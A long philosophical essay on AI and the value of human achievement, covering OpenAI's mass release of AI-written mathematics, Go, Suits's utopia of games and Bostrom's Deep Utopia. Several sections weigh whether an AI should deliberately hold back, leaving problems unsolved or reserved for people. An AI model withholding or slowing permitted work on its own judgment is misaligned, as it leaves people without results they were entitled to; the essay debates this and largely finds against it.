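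OpenAI's own effort was much larger, but each result took little work from people. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay to use. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt, which told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

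One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly one half. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a region that keeps narrowing as one moves up the plane. The manuscript contains a claimed proof by OpenAI's model that there are no zeros wherever the real part is greater than seven eighths, which is a strip of constant width. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal.

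Nobody had checked most of these claims independently when OpenAI published them. A computer can confirm that a Lean proof contains no gaps, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about an earlier batch of OpenAI results. Sources differ on how many of the October results came with Lean proofs. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), citing The Economist, says that 127 papers did, while Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that OpenAI had formalized 300 results. They may be counting different things, since papers and results don't always correspond one to one.

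A missing Lean proof is a reason for caution, though it does not show that a result is wrong. The three manuscripts that OpenAI had withdrawn by the time thezvi wrote about the release all lacked Lean proofs. But a Lean proof can be much longer than the original argument. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, its argument took 18 pages and a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

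A correct proof is also of little use to people who can't follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. When he tried to read the paper, he found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. If the paper is right, he has lost the chance to solve the problem himself and does not yet understand the answer.

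### What mathematicians want

If mathematicians mainly wanted answers, they should have welcomed the release once somebody had checked it, but many say that they want something else. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of research is human understanding. He thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, and compares them to children who need years to grow. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its "residue". He therefore thinks that his colleagues' anxiety is legitimate but that they are worried about losing the wrong thing.

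The medallists' declaration, which Tao published on his blog, explains how solving problems has served understanding. Solving a famous problem is a sign that somebody has found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spend years simplifying until students can learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems to develop their skills. When a machine produces only the answer, the answer no longer brings these benefits, much as a student who copies her homework gets the right answer without learning anything.

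Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, writes in The Week that mathematicians pose problems because they are "interesting journeys", on which people find new tools, take fruitful detours and think of questions that nobody had asked, whereas AI models skip to the end. The benefits she lists are all things the journey leads to. If an AI supplied the proof along with the tools, the detours, the new questions and an excellent textbook, her reasons for objecting would no longer apply. Anyone who still felt a loss would have to value working things out for its own sake.

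Some mathematicians doubt that there is a conflict. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups is a human result, yet its proof fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. If many mathematicians have to work together to interpret a machine's proof, Nguyen does not think this is necessarily bad. His example shows that people already rely on proofs they cannot take in alone. But mathematicians wrote that proof, and each part of it was understood by at least one person when it was new.

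Mathematicians' behavior suggests that many of them also care about being first. The Week reports that some now publish papers early so that AI does not beat them to the result, and that others no longer end their papers with open conjectures in case bots collect them. Someone who cared only about understanding would have little reason to do either. But mathematicians get jobs and grants by proving new theorems, so they may be protecting their careers rather than valuing being first for its own sake.

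### Amundsen, Fleming and the leaflet

Lederman grew up thinking that making a discovery was one way to live a good life, and he compares research with polar exploration. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag. First visits are scarce because each place has only one, and the same is true of first proofs. If discovery is valuable in its own right and machines make all the remaining discoveries, people will permanently lose the chance to do something valuable.

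Lederman would partly like this argument to succeed, but his case of Fleming and the alien has persuaded him that being first is not what matters. He concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, which may be joy for the discoverer, understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

He is right about being first. But Fleming still noticed the mould for himself, and his patients still depended on him, so we can't tell from this case whether working something out has value of its own. To test that, suppose the alien had left a leaflet on what penicillin does and how to find it, and Fleming had followed the instructions. Suppose also that he enjoyed himself just as much, came to understand penicillin just as well and saved just as many people. Everything Lederman lists is still there, but Fleming seems to have achieved less.

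Lederman could reply that we are used to admiring people who work things out because this usually benefits everyone, and that we keep doing so even when it makes no difference. That may be part of the explanation, but we also admire people who work out things that others already know. Ramanujan learned mathematics from a few books, and Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work before he came to England was rediscovery. The world gained little from a second proof of a known theorem, but finding one alone was still a great feat.

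A machine that proves a theorem before people do takes away their chance to be first, which probably matters little. Working out the proof may matter more, and people can still do that if they leave the machine's version unread, as Scholze generally does with text written by AI.

It would be harder for them than it was for Ramanujan, though. He thought he was adding something to mathematics because he did not know that other people had already found the same results. A mathematician who knows that a machine has settled her question can no longer hope to do that. She also has no easy way to show that she found the proof herself. An audience can watch two people play Go in a room with no phones and see that the moves are their own, but a written proof looks the same whether its author spent four years on it or read the machine's version last week.

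Lederman's comparisons with sport are only partly reassuring. He points out that nobody gave up the high jump when people invented aircraft, and hopes that we may come to value the sport of understanding with our own brains. Polak objects that we watch a high jumper to see a person jump, whereas other people want the final product of intellectual work. Lederman answers that what we value in intellectual work could change. It could, but only if people found a way of doing mathematics together that made the effort visible, such as working on a problem in front of colleagues. At present, mathematicians are paid for the product they submit.

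Lederman also admits that his argument does not console him. His job as a philosopher is to produce knowledge, and he says he would feel as Lee did if there were an automated champion of philosophy. He suspects that he and Lee have out-of-date values, which a future culture will rightly revise. But the fact that he got these values from his upbringing does not show that they are mistaken, since most people learn to value friendship and knowledge that way too. To show that they are mistaken, he needs the argument about the alien, which shows only that priority is overrated.

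He does think that understanding some truths, perhaps including those of mathematics, is good in itself, even if someone or something else understood them first. Nobody can understand a truth for another person. An AI can explain a proof, but the reader still has to follow it, and following a hard proof may itself be an achievement.

### The achievement gap

Go players mostly play for the sake of playing, but most people who do difficult things do them at work, where somebody pays for the result. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think that automation creates "achievement gaps" in the workplace. Others had already argued that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody responsible for it. Danaher and Nyholm argue that, similarly, when a machine does something good, there may be nobody who has achieved it.

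As Karlan describes their argument, someone who helps to build a car on an assembly line takes part in a difficult process with a valuable result. When robots do most of the building, her job may become looking after them and following their instructions. She still helps to produce cars, but much less of the result is her achievement. Karlan notes that keeping a complicated machine running might be an achievement too. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on how demanding the new job is, as well as on how much of the old job the machine has taken over.

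Karlan thinks the more serious danger is displacement, where people stop doing the difficult thing at all. His example is protein folding. Biologists once needed great skill to predict how a protein would fold, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began to do this very accurately. A person could still learn the old skill, and it might be as valuable an achievement as ever. But universities paid for it because other biologists needed the predictions. If people are no longer needed to make them, anyone who practises the skill will be doing it for its own sake, and hardly anyone can afford to do that full-time.

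Pure mathematics may be in a similar position, even though most mathematicians do not work on practical problems. Universities pay them for new theorems, and a young mathematician needs some to get a job. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said OpenAI's release wiped out some early-career researchers' entire research programmes. They can still think about the same questions, but they may no longer be paid to do so.

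Mathematicians might instead be paid to make sense of the machines' proofs. Finding the idea in a bad 100-page manuscript can be as hard as ordinary research, so on Bradford's account, which measures difficulty by effort, it would often be just as much of an achievement. But the same model, or the next one, may soon explain its own proofs better than people can. Mathematicians would then have to read and understand its explanations, and nobody is paid a salary for that.

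Tasioulas's example of a job to hand over to robots is bomb disposal, which is an easy case because a person who fails at it dies. Predicting how proteins fold is safe and absorbing, so the people who did it lost more and gained less from being replaced. But other people need the predictions to develop medicines, and it would be strange to make them wait so that a biologist could keep her job. Her employer would do better to give her something difficult that AI cannot yet do, or to pay her to continue work she finds worthwhile.

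Karlan's worry about unequal access also fits mathematics better than Go. A Go player with a gaming computer has as good a teacher as the world champion does. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company is offering its best ChatGPT models free to 100,000 scientists and mathematicians. But OpenAI had not released the model that produced the October results, so mathematicians outside the company could not use it on their own problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI had also solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move, using thousands of AI agents over 88 hours. Few universities could pay for anything similar, and a mathematician with only a gaming computer has no chance of reaching such a result before OpenAI.

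### What an AI should leave alone

In Go, an AI needs to hold back very little. Players need matches to be free of AI help, and they can arrange that by banning phones and computers. An AI with good values would also refuse to pass moves to a cheat, but fairness to the opponent is reason enough for that. It need not withhold knowledge about Go, since players have used such knowledge to improve. AlphaGo's makers could have spared Lee his disappointment only by keeping strong programs out of the game for his whole career. If Karlan is right about the value of being the greatest, that would have protected something of little value, and other players would have learned less.

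In mathematics, whether an AI should hold back depends on what people want from a problem. If they want understanding, an AI should explain its proofs well, release them at a pace people can absorb, and help anyone who asks. This would mean working more slowly, but not leaving anything unsolved. There is no reason to solve a problem and then keep the solution secret for good, because nobody can learn from a proof they never see. People might also spend years looking for it, wrongly believing that nobody had found it.

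If working things out is also valuable for its own sake, an AI has some reason to leave a problem alone, at least when someone has spent years on it and has a real chance of solving it, and nobody needs the solution in the meantime. Zaremsky's work on the Boone–Higman conjecture may have met these conditions, but most of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried may not have, if nobody was working on them.

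An AI could not easily tell which problems to leave, since mathematicians do not usually announce what they are working on, and some now have reason to hide it. It would do better to let them choose, the mildest of the four forms of holding back. They could list the problems they want to keep for a few years and ask for help with the rest. They would sometimes disagree, because one person's life's work may be a step in someone else's proof. The AI might tell the second person that she can assume the result, or prove only the part she needs, though the first person would learn something about the problem either way.

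One AI's restraint would not achieve much if another solved the problem the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI said it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. A list of reserved problems could make things worse, because any company that wanted attention could use it to find the problems people cared about most.

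## Suits's utopia, where only games are left

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argues that if machines met all our needs, we would spend our lives playing games, and that this would be the ideal way to live. He would have said that a mathematician who leaves a machine's proof unread so that she can look for one herself is playing a game, because she has made her work harder on purpose. If Suits is right, an AI does not have to leave people any problems, since they can make their own.

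The book retells Aesop's fable about a grasshopper who plays all summer while the ants store food, and who dies when winter comes. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. In passages quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026), his Grasshopper reasons that people work when they have to give up something good, such as leisure, to get something better, such as survival. Ideally, they would never have to. So the goal of work is to make work unnecessary, much as the goal of preventive medicine is a world where nobody needs a doctor. The ants never ask what they would do if they succeeded. The Grasshopper thinks they would play, and that this justifies working in the meantime.

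### The parts of a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used "game" as his main example of a word that nobody can define by listing what all its instances have in common. Suits thought he could define it. In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version has four parts, and a 200-metre race has all of them:

- a goal, which is to cross a line on the track before the other runners. Suits calls it the prelusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for "game") because people can describe it, and reach it, without playing anything;
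- permitted means, which here are running on the track, around the bend;
- constitutive rules, which forbid more efficient means, such as cutting across the infield;
- the lusory attitude, which is the runner's willingness to accept these rules because without them there would be no race.

A runner who cuts across the infield may reach the line first, but she has not won, because winning means getting there first within the rules. If she cheats for the prize money, Suits would say she has stopped trying to win and is trying to get money instead.

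The lusory attitude distinguishes players from people who do things the hard way because they have no choice. In his exchange with Tasioulas, Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer uses inefficient means, but he would gladly use the machine if he had one, so he is not playing a game.

Jesper Juul, who studies video games, objects that a race could let runners cut across the infield, in which case its rules would permit the most efficient means. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, replies that this would just be a shorter race with its own restrictions, since the runners still couldn't ride bicycles or set bear traps for their rivals.

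Suits's definition does not require players to enjoy the difficulty. A professional golfer who cares only about money still accepts the rule against carrying the ball to the hole, because he has to play golf to get paid. But nobody in Suits's utopia needs money, so, as Hurka points out, everyone there would be an amateur who accepts the rules because they make the game hard.

### The house-builder and the scientist

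Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, describes how Suits's utopia works. If someone wants a house, he only has to think of one, and machines that read his mind will build it. Nobody has to do one thing to get another. Nobody has to seek knowledge either, since everything that can be known is already known. People might travel, talk and lie on beaches for a while, but the Grasshopper expects them to tire of this and turn to games.

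Their games would include activities that look like work, as well as chess and golf. One inhabitant decides to build houses by carpentry because it takes more skill than ordering them by thought. He fits the definition of a player because his goal is a finished house, which he could have at once, but he rules out the quick way so that he can do carpentry. A scientist who does research when all the answers are available is also playing a game. She wants to know something but chooses not to look it up, like someone who does a crossword without turning to the solutions.

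The carpenter may hammer exactly as he did before the machines arrived, but his work is now a game because he has an easier way to get the house and turns it down. On Suits's definition, an AI could therefore turn almost any job into a game by learning to do it better, provided that people kept doing it by choice. The AI would not have to hold back, because the carpenter himself refuses the easy way. It would only have to leave his house alone until he asks for help.

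Carpentry is easier to turn into a game than some other jobs. The carpenter can live in the house he builds, and it doesn't matter much if the roof leaks. But a surgeon who operated by hand when a machine would be safer would be risking her patient's life for a game. Unless patients agreed to this, she would have to operate on simulated ones, so her game would be much less like the job it replaced than the carpenter's is.

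### "Merely games"

Suits's utopia does not last. The Grasshopper imagines that its inhabitants would come to see their lives as "merely games" and therefore "scarcely worth living". In the passage Mitchell quotes, they begin by persuading themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. Finally, they pass a law against using the computers. After a while, everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games and thinks of them as vital tasks, and games become a way to pass the time again.

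Suits presents this as a story about self-deception, but the law makes the false belief partly true. Once nobody may use the computers, people without houses do depend on carpenters. The inhabitants are wrong only in thinking that things have to be this way. Their law leaves them in the same position as an AI's absence would, and people who have to wait for houses are worse off as a result.

Scholars disagree about what Suits meant. Mitchell takes the ending as an invitation to ask how people came to value work above play, though he is still unsure about parts of the chapter after reading it a dozen times. Allan Bäck dismissed Suits's utopianism as "postmodern babble". Francisco Javier López Frías reads the utopia as an ideal that can guide people even if they never reach it.

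Whatever Suits meant, it matters here whether the inhabitants were right to think their lives worthless. If they were, games cannot replace needed work. If they were wrong, they lacked only a better opinion of games. A benevolent AI would still have to take their despair seriously, because people who believe their lives are worthless are usually unhappy, but it could try to change their minds instead of giving them real problems.

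Some people might be hard to persuade that a life of games is worth living. Suits tells a story about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who live in a town called Rien-à-faire ("nothing to do"). They take up games but find the rules arbitrary and soon cheat outrageously. One chess match involves quick-drying glue and ends with both men exhausted on the floor. They conclude that the only game without artificial limits is a fight to the death. Abdul has so little to live for that he idly thinks about suicide.

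Mitchell reads the story as a criticism of people who will follow an argument anywhere, even to murder. The story also describes people for whom a utopia of games would not work. The generals have free time, good health and a worthy opponent, but they lack the lusory attitude. They want to win and see the rules as something in the way.

### A ball in a hole

Hurka accepts Suits's definition, but he thinks games are one good among several, not the highest good. He offers two reasons why they are good. First, good games are difficult, and he believes difficulty is what makes achievements valuable. (He sets aside games like rock, paper, scissors, which have little challenge.) Second, the player's attitude can add value, because he thinks it is good to love a good thing for the feature that makes it good. If your happiness is good, for example, it is good for me to be pleased about it. A golfer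 who plays for the challenge gets both kinds of value, since she is doing something difficult and doing it because it is difficult. The farmer who wishes he had a machine gets only the value of the difficulty.

Games also let us see the value of difficulty on its own. The farmer's crop feeds his family, which makes it easy to overlook any other value in his work. A ball in a hole is no use to anyone, so if a fine round of golf is worth anything apart from the pleasure, its value must come from how the ball got there. Hurka rejects Aristotle's view that when an activity aims at a further product, the product must be better than the activity. He finds the opposite view in Karl Marx, who expected people to go on wanting to work after they had overcome scarcity.

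Hurka thinks that an activity such as saving Venice or freeing a nation is better because its result is good. A game cannot have this extra value. People in Suits's utopia could go through all the procedures of farming and medicine, but a machine would supply the food and the cures at the push of a button, so they would not feed or cure anyone who would otherwise have gone without. Hurka concludes that the utopia would lack the important good of producing good things that would not otherwise exist.

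Hurka supports this by saying that we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. This comparison doesn't settle much, because Mandela spent 27 years in prison and much of our admiration is for his courage. A better comparison is between two surgeons who perform the same difficult operation equally well. One patient would have died without it, while the other would have recovered anyway, though nobody could have known this at the time. The first surgeon's achievement seems better, even though she was no braver or more skilful. If so, Hurka is right that a good result adds to the value of an achievement. If the result mattered only for the patient, it would be hard to explain why the second surgeon would be disappointed to learn that her operation was unnecessary.

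The surgeons' case also shows that some people would lose more than others if games replaced work. Hurka notes that businesses often aim only at market share, and that it makes no difference to the world whether people drink Coke or Pepsi. Apart from the salary, a person who has spent years winning customers from Pepsi has been doing something much like playing a game. She might take up competitive bridge instead and lose nothing, whereas a nurse who did the same would give up work that helped people.

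In his reply to Hurka, Tasioulas argues that the main good internal to playing a game is play, not achievement. If he is right, the popularity of games is weaker evidence that they could replace the achievements people now find at work, since a life of games might be delightful and still contain little achievement. *Games and the Good Life* argues that games have both kinds of value, which seems more plausible. Children playing tag are mostly just playing, but a chess champion has clearly achieved something too.

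The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen emphasizes aesthetic value instead, such as the elegance a player finds in her own solution to a problem. Hurka (2022) agrees that games offer such experiences and that these are worth having, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as Nguyen claims. Even if Nguyen is right, aesthetic value would give people another reason to play games but would not restore what the surgeon loses when nobody needs her.

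### Danaher's case for a life of games

Danaher argues that we should aim for a utopia of games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), as quoted by Lederman, he writes that "Work is bad for most people most of the time", and he wants to hasten the day when nobody needs human workers. He considers whether people could merge with machines to stay useful, but he prefers a future where they stop trying to be useful and spend their time on games and other pursuits they choose.

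Many people agree with Suits about work. Lederman describes Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker from Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him some time for himself, so he gave up looking and cycled to Tibet. His 2021 post defending "lying flat" spread quickly among overworked young people in China. Luo wanted time to read philosophy, and he didn't need anyone to set him problems.

Several theories of achievement also support Danaher. If the value of an achievement comes from effort and competence, as Bradford thinks, succeeding at a hard game can be as valuable an achievement as succeeding at a hard job. Hirji thinks achievements test the limits of a person's capacities. On that view, many people would do better to leave their jobs, because a good game can test reason, will and creativity at once, while tightening the same bolt all day doesn't test much.

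Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, argues that Suits gives us no good reason to believe a life of games would be ideal. Suits says little about which games people would play in his utopia, except that they would be magnificent. Yorke thinks nobody could say more, because a culture in which people never need to do anything would be too different from ours for us to imagine. We cannot judge a life to be the best possible if we don't know what it would be like. He suggests that Suits's vision is more useful as a guide to designing better games now.

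Danaher can avoid part of this objection because he only has to show that a life of games would be better than most people's working lives, not that it would be ideal. He can point to chess and climbing, which already exist. But some of Yorke's worry remains. Most people who now say they love climbing have jobs, or used to, and climb at weekends. We know much less about how climbing would seem to someone who had never needed to do anything else. Boredom is an obvious danger, and Yorke devotes a chapter to it.

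Polak, the commenter who disagreed with Lederman about the high jump, thinks Suits's answer would satisfy very few people. He suggests that only academics could believe most people would find meaning without goals beyond games. Lederman replies that academics are often worse than other people at finding meaning this way, because they love their jobs and get less of their satisfaction from hobbies. Another commenter, Hyman Rosen, says he has been happily retired for over four years with films, books and video games, although people told him he wouldn't be happy.

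Rosen's case is encouraging, but it helps Danaher less than it seems to. Rosen says he is looking for low-key entertainment, not meaning, so he may be happy without achieving much. He also retired into a world where other people still had work to do. Neither he nor Polak can tell us how most people would feel if nobody had work to do.

### Hunters and fake jobs

The heads of two leading AI companies are more confident. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Lederman quotes, says that hunter-gatherers could have thought that "life is meaningless without hunting" and that our well-fed society had no purpose. Sam Altman of OpenAI concedes that future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but he has "no doubt they will feel incredibly important and satisfying to the people doing them".

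People probably adapt better than they expect to. But when people stopped hunting, they still had to grow food, build houses and look after the sick. They replaced some problems they had to solve with others, so we cannot learn from their history what happens when there are none left.

Altman's comparison has a similar weakness. A subsistence farmer would be wrong to call an air traffic controller's job fake because she produces nothing he could eat, since planes would crash if she stopped. Jobs in a world where AI met every need could feel just as important to the people doing them, but the farmer would have some reason to call those jobs fake, because everyone's needs would still be met if the work stopped.

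Altman predicts only how the jobs will feel, and people can be wrong about whether their work matters. The carpenters in Suits's story felt important after everyone forgot about the machines. Satisfaction is still worth having, and if Altman is right, fewer people will despair as Suits's utopians did. But anyone who would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine will also want to know whether the jobs are actually important.

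### What games leave out

If effort and competence are all that make achievement valuable, step 4 of the argument for holding back fails, because games would make up for what people lose. An AI could cure every disease and prove every theorem, as long as it stayed out of people's games unless invited and perhaps helped people like Ivan and Abdul learn to enjoy them.

If Hurka is right, games can supply only part of the value. They leave out doing something good for others that would not have happened otherwise. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the manager of a robot factory promises to free everyone from the degradation of labour, and his engineer protests that "There was something good in service". Lederman agrees with the engineer on this point, though he would accept the loss.

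Some kinds of service would survive. A tennis player needs her doubles partner to turn up, and a man who wants to play chess with his brother will not be satisfied with a program. Lederman suggests that people might also keep caring for each other in small ways, even if a robot would do it better, because the value of helping could outweigh the difference in quality. In all these cases, it matters who helps. It matters much less when someone is starving or has cancer, and an AI could take over that work completely.

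Such service could continue only if somebody still needed it, since a doctor cannot save a life unless someone is in danger of dying. Hurka compares this with the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, which Moore thought much better than compassion for imaginary pain. It would be monstrous to keep people in pain so that others could feel compassion for them, and Hurka does not suggest anything like it. He thinks a utopia of games could be better on balance than any world in which people's work was still useful.

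So a defender of holding back can use Hurka to show that people would lose something, but not that an AI should prevent the loss. To show the second, the defender needs problems that are worth solving for their results but don't cause much suffering while people work on them. These may be hard to find, because waiting for a more beneficial solution usually does more harm.

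## Bostrom's solved world and problems left on purpose

If games lack something that necessary work provides, an AI might supply it by deliberately leaving a few necessary problems unsolved. Readers have asked whether that would work in response to *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom's 2024 book on how people would live if AI went as well as it possibly could. Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed that year, wrote the book as a week of fictional lectures by an older version of himself. It explores many answers without firmly defending most of them.

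### Exercise, study and children

If machines did every job, people would be redundant in a way that Bostrom calls shallow. Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher at Singapore Management University, says in his review that Bostrom's book treats this as a relatively superficial problem. The proposed solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. Cuthbertson writes in *AI and the meaning of life* that this would mean uprooting the whole school curriculum.

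Deep redundancy is harder to deal with, because people's free time would lose its practical point too. Someone who retires today might take up running to stay healthy. In Bostrom's solved world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. If she ran to improve her mood, technology could do that as well. She could still run because she liked it, but many people who run in cold, wet weather do not much like it. Arena Magazine reports Bostrom's general point that many activities we think of as valuable in themselves have a large practical component and lose their appeal without it.

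Studying might become unnecessary too. To teach someone Mandarin by editing her brain, a machine would have to read the connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and then change millions or more of them without damaging what she already knew. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that this is a task for a mature superintelligence, and that reading, thinking and talking will remain the best methods until then. But once a machine could do it, a student who spent three years learning Mandarin would know no more than a neighbour who had it added to her brain in an afternoon. The carpenter in Suits's utopia at least acquires a skill by building his own house, but with this machine he could have the skill without building anything.

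Raising children is the most troubling example, because the child might be worse off for the sake of the parent's sense of purpose. Bostrom imagines an AI that is better than any parent at teaching, comforting and changing nappies. Parents who did these things themselves would then, in a phrase Cuthbertson quotes, be "slightly harming" their child. Bostrom told Bi that a robot replacement would still lack something, even if nobody could tell it from the original parent, because continuing an existing relationship has value. That seems right for a six-year-old who loves her father, but it is less clear for a newborn, who has no such history with anyone and could form her first attachment to the machine.

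If the harm is slight, most people would probably accept it. A father who teaches his daughter to swim, when he could have paid for a better instructor, does not wrong her. But we could not say the same if the AI were so much better than him that her health depended on it.

In what Bostrom calls a plastic utopia, people could also change their own bodies and minds however they liked. They could remove their boredom, but they could just as easily remove the wish to do anything. Bostrom compares practical needs, such as having to pay rent and brush our teeth, to the exoskeleton that gives an insect its shape. These needs shape our days, and he wonders if we would become contented "pleasure blobs" without them.

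### Five defences

Bostrom offers five defences against this kind of emptiness, each adding to the one before, and the first is pleasure. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says raw pleasure might be the most important single thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures available there. If hedonists are right, enough pleasure could make up for any achievement people lost, but anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will want more than pleasure.

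His next defence is "experience texture", which means that the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as a beautiful painting or a deep truth. Technology could also give a person the taste of a great critic. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Bostrom's answer to the fear that people who lived for centuries would use up all the good art. Shakespeare might become boring after a few decades of study, but Bostrom thinks that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, could be as good as one she drank a century earlier. This is a fair answer to the worry about boredom, but it does not replace achievement, because someone whose good taste came from a machine did not develop it herself.

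People could also do things for their own sake. Alexander imagines a British aristocrat who walks his dog, drinks his tea and reads Jane Austen by the fire. An AI cannot make the walk redundant by finishing it sooner, because the man is not trying to get anywhere. Nobody would say he is wasting his life in a pleasure machine, though he doesn't achieve much.

Artificial purpose is the defence that comes closest to saving achievement. A person adopts a goal to have something to strive for and, as in Suits's games, rules out the easy ways of reaching it. Bostrom's example is golf, which an AI cannot play for her. On Bradford's account, she loses nothing by having chosen the goal herself.

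Alexander is not sure that sport would survive, though. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training plan exactly how much she could lift in two years, he thinks weightlifting would become dull, with the gold medal going to whoever missed no training sessions. This seems a bigger problem for the audience than for the lifters, who would still have to lift the weights. His worry about bodies is more serious. If people can buy new bodies, the richest competitor may simply buy the best one. A climber who wants Everest to be hard has to refuse the helicopter, and then also stronger lungs and a drug that makes the cold feel pleasant. She can refuse all of these, but no fact about the mountain determines which aids she should refuse.

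Bostrom's last defence is "sociocultural entanglement", meaning the purposes that people get from each other and from their traditions. A guest who has agreed to speak at a wedding cannot properly hand the job to an AI, even if the AI writes a better speech. Robots that performed a religious ritual would not be keeping the tradition alive. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do so. Bostrom thinks we barely notice many reasons of this kind because urgent problems such as cancer and injustice make them seem minor. Honouring one's ancestors might rightly matter more to people who had no such emergencies.

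It might also matter to them in a way that nobody would admire. In *Blahtopias*, Brennan (2026) worries about futures that are merely dreary, and quotes Clara Collier's description of the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. The duke of Saint-Simon had wealth, leisure, and the best plays and music in Europe, and he spent much of his life disputing which families could use a certain emblem and who could wear a ceremonial hat in front of a duke. His purposes came from other people and from tradition, as Bostrom recommends. One could reply that he was badly educated for leisure, but Bostrom himself points out that people who can afford everything often compete for things that only one of them can have, like the longest yacht in the world.

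Bostrom has since given more everyday examples. The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* reports that, on a New York Times podcast, Bostrom pointed to young children, and to retired people with money and good health, who often have great lives without working. The retired people play golf, which is an artificial purpose, and see their grandchildren, who want to see them in particular. The AI Philosopher objects that people who take without giving are freeloaders, and recalls how he used to get his school friends to buy him lunch. But his friends had to pay for that lunch, whereas if AI produced everything and minded nothing, no one would lose anything by providing for us. The objection would be much stronger if the AIs had interests of their own, which Bostrom thinks is possible.

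### A friend who wants it done by you

Bostrom answers the objection that a golfer's purposes are fake by arguing that one person can give another a real purpose. Suppose Ben cares about whether Anna gets what she wants, and Anna wants Ben to climb Everest by himself. Ben now has a goal that he did not make up, and he can reach it only by making the climb himself. Anna might even have adopted the wish as a gift to him. Bostrom admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common.

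Anna wants Ben himself to climb Everest, so no AI could do it for him. In that sense she has a need that only he can meet. But in a plastic utopia she could also ask an AI to remove the wish, and then she would need nothing from him. In Alexander's version of the story, which he calls a little gimmicky, Anna promises to be sad unless Ben reaches the top. Ben can spare her that sadness by climbing, but she would have been just as well off if she had never made the promise. He has a real reason to climb, but only because the two of them created the problem that his climb solves.

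Anna's gift might not be very welcome, either. Ben may have been happy at home with his crossword, and now he has to choose between a dangerous climb and disappointing his friend. If she did this without asking, he could reasonably call it emotional blackmail.

The idea works better when nobody is trying to give anyone a purpose. Suppose a girl playing in her first concert wants her father to be there. She did not form this wish to keep him busy, and she would not be grateful to an AI that offered to remove it. A robot in his seat would not satisfy her wish. Her father is needed, but turning up is not much of an achievement. If she wants him to accompany her on the piano, and he has to practise for months, he is needed for something difficult.

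That would preserve an important part of what people now get from work, but not the part that comes from meeting needs like a surgical patient's, where it hardly matters who helps. A defender of holding back also wants an AI to leave some of those needs for people to meet.

### A theorem or an evil left in place

An AI could always set aside some unexplored mathematics, or some evil that nobody has dealt with yet, but David Udell, a reader of Bostrom's book, thinks that doing so would defeat the purpose. In his view, you are not really being kind when you protect people from a danger you had to ask the AI to leave in place, and you have not really made a pioneering discovery if the AI had to take care not to spoil the theorem for you.

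He is right about the danger. Imagine a firefighter who persuades the town council not to install sprinklers because he would miss his work. A house burns down, and he carries out a child who would otherwise have died. But she was in danger only because he had blocked the sprinklers, so overall he has not helped her. If the council had decided against sprinklers on its own, his rescue would have been as good as any other.

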